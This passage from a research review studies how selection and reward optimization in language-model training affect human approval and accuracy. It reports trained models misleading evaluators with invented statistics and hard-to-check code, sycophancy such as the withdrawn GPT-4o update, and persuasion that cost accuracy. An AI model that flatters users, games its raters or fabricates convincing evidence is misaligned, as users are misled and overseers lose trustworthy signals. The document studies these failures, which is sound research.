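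Adding a critic removed the decline on programming questions. Letting the first model reply to the criticism raised accuracy on programming and puzzles but lowered it on proofs. Selecting the most effective criticism instead of an arbitrary one made no measurable difference. Giving the first model extra time to think, matched to the length of the debates, didn't prevent the decline on programming questions, but it worked better than debate on proofs. These results are preliminary because there were so few questions and no actual training.

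### Whether fresh labels can keep up

Developers can try to correct a reward model's errors by having raters judge new outputs as training changes them, then updating the reward model. An online essay on vulnerable AI systems argued that this may not be enough, because training strongly rewards a model for exploiting any AI that scores it. As evidence that a system can perform well without being robust, the essay described an attack program that beat a superhuman Go program in 97% of games and was trained with less than 14% of the compute used to train the Go program.

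A commenter replied that a reward model only has to be right about the outputs the current model writes. If training exploits an error in the reward model, the bad outputs appear in the next batch, raters reject them, and the reward model improves. A fragile reward model therefore only means the developer needs more labels, and larger models seemed to need fewer. On this view, true quality should keep rising as long as labels arrive often enough.

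A defender of the essay accepted the mechanism but doubted the numbers. If raters have to correct most errors one at a time, the number of labels needed could grow exponentially. This would be worst when developers train a model to do things people can't yet do, since that takes many more steps. The defender also worried that training might reward bad behaviour once and that later corrections would teach the model to hide it. If the defender is right, true quality will fall between batches of labels, stronger models will find errors sooner, and correction will not fully repair a model.

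An exploit that spreads quickly can become common between batches of comparisons. Suppose an exploit starts at one in a million outputs and doubles in frequency at every training step. If raters compare 64 pairs at each step, they will on average have seen one instance of it by the time it makes up 0.4% of outputs. If they compare 64 pairs only at every tenth step, its frequency can go from 0.01%, where a batch would almost certainly contain no instances, to about 10% by the next batch.

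Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit of fresh labels from their fitted curve. If a developer covers a total distance d in k equal stages, training a new reward model for each, the final gold score is b·d·ln k higher than with a single stage. Each doubling of the number of stages adds the same amount, so each extra stage adds less than the one before. The calculation assumes that a and b stay constant and that distances add up across stages.

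Wolf and colleagues' experiments support parts of both predictions. They ran four rounds, with a 7-billion-parameter reward model supplying new labels in each. The gap between proxy and gold scores shrank, and the collapse beyond 200 nats disappeared when they restarted training from the original model each time. Keeping the labels from all rounds worked best. But the gains levelled off after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth. When each round instead continued from the previous round's model, the damage persisted, and the average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. These results favour rolling the model back after each correction, as the essay's defender had suggested.

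*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) supports the commenter more strongly. The researchers updated a reward model and a 9-billion-parameter language model after every 64 comparisons, choosing pairs whose outcome the reward model was unsure about. With fewer than 20,000 simulated labels, this method matched conventional training on 200,000 labels collected in advance. They project that a million labels would match a billion used conventionally, but they haven't tested that.

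Aouad and colleagues derived the rule that each extra bit of useful movement takes twice as many labels, but only for comparisons chosen in advance. They leave adaptive collection to future work. Collecting fresh labels as the model improves may avoid this exponential growth, because raters then judge the better outputs that the model has already learned to write.

Asghari and colleagues also report that earlier online methods "tank" after some number of batches, even though labels keep arriving. This seems to fit the defender's prediction, but they prevented the collapse by adding a small positive constant to each training signal, without collecting labels any faster. The cause may therefore have been an unstable training method rather than errors growing faster than new labels could correct them.

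The commenter also suggested that direct preference optimization would remove the problem, since it uses no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that such methods follow the same curve that Gao and colleagues fitted for reinforcement learning, with GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality. Even without a separate reward model, the language model makes errors in what it learns from a limited set of choices.

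None of these experiments used human raters, so they test only whether fresh labels correct a reward model's own errors. If all the raters like padding, each new batch of labels will favor padded memos, and a more accurate reward model will reward padding more reliably.

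## What studies with human raters show

Studies with human judges can reveal the quirks of real raters, but few report enough detail to count the bits of selection. The best-known study tests whether training on human approval makes wrong answers more convincing.

### Wrong answers that people accept

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained two 7-billion-parameter models with reinforcement learning and had people check outputs from before and after training. One model answered questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens, choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The other wrote Python programs to solve algorithmic problems.

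For the questions, 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right and could consult the passage. For the programs, ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to decide whether the code was correct and could run it on their own test cases. Evaluators earned more money for correct verdicts and didn't know which version of the model had written an output.

The training used substitutes for human judgment. For the questions, one reward model was trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and another on votes from Chatbot Arena. For the programs, the reward was for passing the two simplest tests, because students in a pilot study wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program.

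| Task and source of reward | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, verdicts on arguments | +6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

True accuracy barely changed. With the Chatbot Arena reward, it fell by 1.8 points while approval rose by 9.4 points. The students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model but made more mistakes. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, had a higher error rate after the model was trained, so a few gullible people don't explain the result.

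The trained question-answering model invented more believable evidence, including statistics, and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and its wrong programs could pass every test an evaluator wrote.

Wen and colleagues don't report the KL divergence between the models before and after training in their main text, so we can't say how many bits of selection the training applied. But we can work out how little could have been enough. Suppose a developer draws two wrong answers to the same question and keeps the one that evaluators find more convincing. If evaluators accept a share p of wrong answers, they accept at most 1−(1−p)² of the winners. The starting rates in the table give limits of 65.2%, 71.6% and 50.4%, slightly above the rates after training of 65.1%, 70.2% and 47.9%.

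A single choice between two outputs, which applies at most one bit of selection, could therefore have had about as much effect as the whole training run. The close match is probably a coincidence, and a real choice would have less effect, because on some questions every wrong answer is convincing and on others none is. Still, evaluators accepted 30% to 47% of the wrong outputs before this training, and the sceptics' argument about common exploits applies directly to rates like these.

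We can also estimate how much information the verdicts on questions gave about the right answer, assuming symmetric errors and equally likely answers. With the Chatbot Arena reward, it fell from 0.025 to 0.001 bits per verdict. With the other reward model, it rose from 0.015 to 0.021 bits, because evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time and anyone who knew this could reverse their verdicts. A developer who tracked only this measure would have seen an improvement, even though the evaluators did worse.

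### Doubts about the training

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* that faults in the training set-up caused much of the effect. They found that the code cut each story to 482 tokens. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86% to 88% of the shortened examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were never given the story. When they repeated the training, the model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

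They then gave both the model and the Chatbot Arena reward model the full story, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy now rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the missing text can't be the only reason for the original decline.

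The programming experiment had a milder version of the problem. Its code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. Chandna and colleagues didn't rerun that experiment.

Wen and colleagues' reply appears in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the critique. They say truncation is common in popular training software, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long text. They stand by their claim that the misleading behaviour was unintended.

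Nobody in this exchange repeated the human study. The finding that people accepted more wrong answers therefore still holds for the models that Wen and colleagues trained, but it is weak evidence about ordinary training. A model that isn't given the relevant part of the story can't learn to answer correctly, however many judgments it receives. It can learn to sound right, and a reward model that isn't given the story can't distinguish sounding right from being right, so selection acted almost entirely on persuasiveness.

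### People facing the best of n

Several other studies used a learned or prompted judge to select outputs and then measured how real people responded. In these studies the number of candidates is known.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had people answer questions about stories they couldn't read, with help from models that could. In one setup, a single model argued for an answer that was wrong half the time. In the other, two models debated, each defending a different answer. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a second copy, prompted to predict the judge's reaction, picked the most persuasive. A program checked which quotations were genuine.

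People were right 60% of the time without help, 78% with a single adviser and 88% with a debate. Each adviser made three arguments, each chosen from 16 candidates. Each choice applied at most four bits of selection, so selection could make any complete set of an adviser's arguments at most 2^12 times as likely. Even with this much selection for persuasiveness, people answered more accurately with an adviser who was wrong half the time than they did alone. Khan and colleagues varied the number of candidates, n, only with model judges, whose accuracy with a single adviser fell as n rose.

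In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) did vary n with real users of a chat app. They trained a reward model on past conversations to predict whether a user would keep talking, then used it to choose each reply from n candidates. Going from four candidates to eight made conversations 6.9% longer, and going from four to 16 made them 13.6% longer. (The paper has an "X" in place of the second figure's margin of error.) Each additional bit of the ceiling, from two to four, thus added nearly seven percentage points to conversation length.

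Irvine and colleagues didn't measure accuracy, which would mean little for chatbots that play friends and fictional characters. They found that an extra second of delay shortened conversations by 3%. If drawing more candidates slowed the replies, the effect of selection was larger than measured.

The largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), measured both influence and accuracy. In its three experiments, nearly 77,000 British adults discussed political issues with models that tried to change their minds. In some conditions, a reward model trained on 56,283 earlier conversations picked the most persuasive of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn (20 in the third experiment).

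For two open Llama models, choosing each reply from 12 candidates moved opinions a further 2.3 points on a 100-point scale and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. This applies at most 3.6 bits of selection per reply, or about 25 bits over a conversation of seven turns, the average length. Choosing from 12 candidates can make any kind of reply at most 12 times as likely, a limit that would have allowed a much larger loss of accuracy than the one observed.

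Selection worked less well on commercial models, adding only 0.6 points on average across the second and third experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that those models' replies may vary less. If so, the reward model would have less variety to choose from, which would lower the KL divergence but not the ceiling.

The false claims seem to have been a by-product. Selection favoured replies with more checkable claims, which were more persuasive across the experiments. When the researchers told a model to use fabricated information, its accuracy fell but it did not become more persuasive. If people respond to the amount of evidence, selection can make a model less truthful even when they don't prefer false claims.

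Training a model to appeal to a simulated audience can also make its writing appeal more to real people. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), people compared product descriptions written by a model before and after such training and said which would make them more likely to buy. They chose the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%. If the same people had picked the better of two descriptions from the untrained model, their pick would be expected to beat a third 66.7% of the time. However, the win rate alone doesn't show how much the training changed the model.

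### Choosing among 27 versions of a model

Companies can also apply best-of-n to whole models. Chatbot Arena ranks models by a score based on users' pairwise votes. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) report in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the site let some companies test several unreleased versions in private and publish only the best score. They found 27 private versions from Meta on the main leaderboard in March 2025, shortly before the release of Llama 4, and 16 more on the leaderboard for models that handle images. The site's operator disputes several numbers in the paper, but not the figure of 27.

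Choosing one of 27 versions applies at most log2 27, or about 4.8, bits of selection. If the company always picks the highest score and scores never tie, the KL divergence is 3.4 bits. The base distribution here covers the versions the company might have built, not the answers one model might give. If 1 in 1,000 such versions won votes by flattery, the published version would do so at most 2.7% of the time.

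The 4.8 bits also exclude what the company learned while testing the versions. If each version had received 2,000 votes, the number the site then required before listing a tested model, the scores would have been based on up to 54,000 votes. Companies can also train on the prompts that users send to their models. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, training on Arena data raised a model's win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%, though a language model graded that test.

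The effect of private testing on rankings is disputed. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but their text gives a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions in one place and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that such figures depend on how widely the simulated versions differ, which the researchers chose. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

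Singh and colleagues also tested the practice on the live site. They submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. Picking the higher scorer of each pair, which applies at most one bit of selection, therefore made a difference of several places in the ranking.

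LMArena replied that the identical copies' confidence intervals overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. That is true, but a company that publishes its best score benefits from noise. If the intervals of roughly ±21 points are the usual 95% intervals, the standard error is about 11 points. The higher of two identical copies would then exceed its true score by about 6 points on average, and the highest of 27 by about 22. More votes per version would reduce both overestimates.

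LMArena is right that this selection bias, which Russo and Zou studied, fades as new votes arrive. It said it would mark a model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes, if the company had tested more than ten versions at once. But new votes don't correct for quirks that most voters share.

In a statement quoted by The Decoder, LMArena's team called it "a positive thing" if testing helps models optimize for millions of people's preferences. Both sides have a stake in the dispute. LMArena runs the leaderboard, and several researchers on the paper work at Cohere, which has models on it.

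### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change looked good alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. An earlier OpenAI account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blames too much attention to short-term feedback.

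The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, but none of the tests used for launch decisions measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial also seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because of the positive results from users, and later called that the wrong decision.

The trial was in effect a test with new raters, and such a test misses any quirk they share with the original raters. Only the experts, who applied a different standard, noticed anything.

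OpenAI's account doesn't give enough information to count the bits. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down carries at most one bit, but OpenAI doesn't say how many ratings it used, how much weight they had against the other rewards, how many responses the model wrote per prompt, or how far the update moved the model. According to the earlier account, OpenAI also trains its models with signals like these, so the previous version may already reflect some of the same preferences. We can count only the decision to launch the new version or keep the old one, which is at most one bit.

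Chandna and colleagues have doubts about the experiment by Wen and colleagues, but they accept that optimizing for user feedback has made production systems mislead people. They think there is much weaker evidence that training on the judgments of paid raters has the same effect.

### What the harm depended on

These cases differ in too many ways for a comparison to show whether harm comes mainly from the number of selections, the share of exploits among the candidates, or the difficulty of spotting errors.

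| Case | Ceiling of the countable choice | Effect on approval or influence | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Unknown | Approval up 6 to 14 points | Almost none |
| Khan and colleagues | 12 bits per adviser | Not compared across n with people | 78% with one adviser, 88% with a debate |
| Irvine and colleagues | 2 to 4 bits per reply | Conversations up to 13.6% longer | Not measured |
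| Hackenburg and colleagues, open models | 3.6 bits per reply | Opinions moved a further 2.3 points | Accurate claims down 2.2 points |
| Meta's 27 versions | 4.8 bits | Higher ranking, size disputed | Not measured |
| GPT-4o update | 1 bit for the launch decision, otherwise unknown | Trial users liked it | No figure published |

There is little evidence on the effect of the number of selections. Irvine and colleagues found that more candidates produced more engagement, but they didn't measure harm. Hackenburg and colleagues found a small loss of accuracy, but they compared selection with no selection and didn't test several values of n on the same models. Across the cases, a higher count clearly doesn't mean more harm. People did well with Khan and colleagues' debaters at 12 bits per adviser, while the GPT-4o update went wrong after a launch decision that counts as one bit, although the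 earlier training surely applied more.

The results of Wen and colleagues fit the idea that the initial share of exploits matters. Before training, evaluators accepted 29.6% of wrong programs, and 41.0% and 46.7% of wrong answers in the two question-answering results. These rates later rose by 18 percentage points for programs and about 24 for questions. Best-of-two selection would produce a similar pattern, since it can raise an initial acceptance rate p by at most p(1−p), which is 21 points for programs and 24 to 25 for questions. But the tasks also differed in their raters, time limits and rewards, and three data points are too few to separate these influences.

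The difficulty of spotting errors has the best support, because Khan and colleagues varied it while keeping n at 16. Adding a second adviser who could expose the first one's mistakes raised human accuracy by ten points. But a debate also presents people with the best available case for the right answer, which may explain part of the gain. The time limits of three and ten minutes in Wen and colleagues' study probably mattered too, but the researchers didn't test longer ones.

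### A direct test

None of these studies varied n with real raters choosing while also keeping the source of the candidates fixed and measuring approval and accuracy separately. An experiment that did all of this would be affordable. A single fixed model could write 64 answers to each of 100 questions whose correct answers the researchers know but the raters don't. Two people would independently score every answer under a time limit. The first score would be used to select an answer and the second to measure approval, so that a first score that was too high by chance wouldn't inflate the measured approval. Accuracy would be measured against the answer key.

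The researchers wouldn't need new answers for each value of n, because the weighting that Gao and colleagues used for their best-of-n curves would give approval and accuracy for every n from 1 to 64. At three minutes each, the 12,800 scores would take 640 hours. Wen and colleagues used 150 hours of human work, and Khan and colleagues used more than a thousand.

With 100 questions, the accuracy figure for n = 64 would have a standard error of up to five points. That is precise enough to detect a 20-point fall but not the 2.2-point loss that Hackenburg and colleagues found. Scoring answers one at a time also differs from comparing them side by side, so as a check, a smaller group of raters should actually choose among two, four and eight answers.

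To separate the explanations, the researchers could use one set of questions that the model gets wrong 5% of the time and another that it gets wrong 40% of the time, and give some raters three minutes and others half an hour. Four candidates per question are enough to separate the two sets if raters always prefer wrong answers, because they would then choose a wrong answer on 19% of questions in the first set and 87% in the second. If the decline in accuracy depends on how well raters spot errors, the extra time should flatten or reverse it, because raters who recognize right answers are more likely to find one when n is larger.

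Two studies from 2026 come close to measuring how human acceptance and accuracy change with n. Arcadia Alignment varied n from 1 to 20 and measured acceptance and accuracy separately, but used a model as the judge. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, used real people but didn't vary n. They set up GPT-5.4-mini as four assistants: one objective, one mildly sycophantic, one strongly sycophantic and one with no special instructions. In one study, 200 people each discussed policy questions with one of the four. In another, 198 people got feedback on emails they had written.

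Naveed and Fain compared four assistants. On benchmark questions where a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the objective assistant was right 81.9% of the time, the ordinary one 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic one 8.7%. Yet people rated the objective assistant as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, whose ratings did not differ significantly from each other. There was also no significant difference in the quality of the final emails across all four. The accuracy figures come from the benchmark, not from the conversations people rated, so the study can't show that anyone preferred a particular wrong answer.

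The study does show that just 0.4 bits of selection, enough to narrow four options to three, could remove the most accurate one. A company that chose among the four assistants by user satisfaction would reject the objective one and have no clear reason to prefer any of the rest. If it then picked at random, it would have a one-in-three chance of releasing the assistant that was right 8.7% of the time under pressure.
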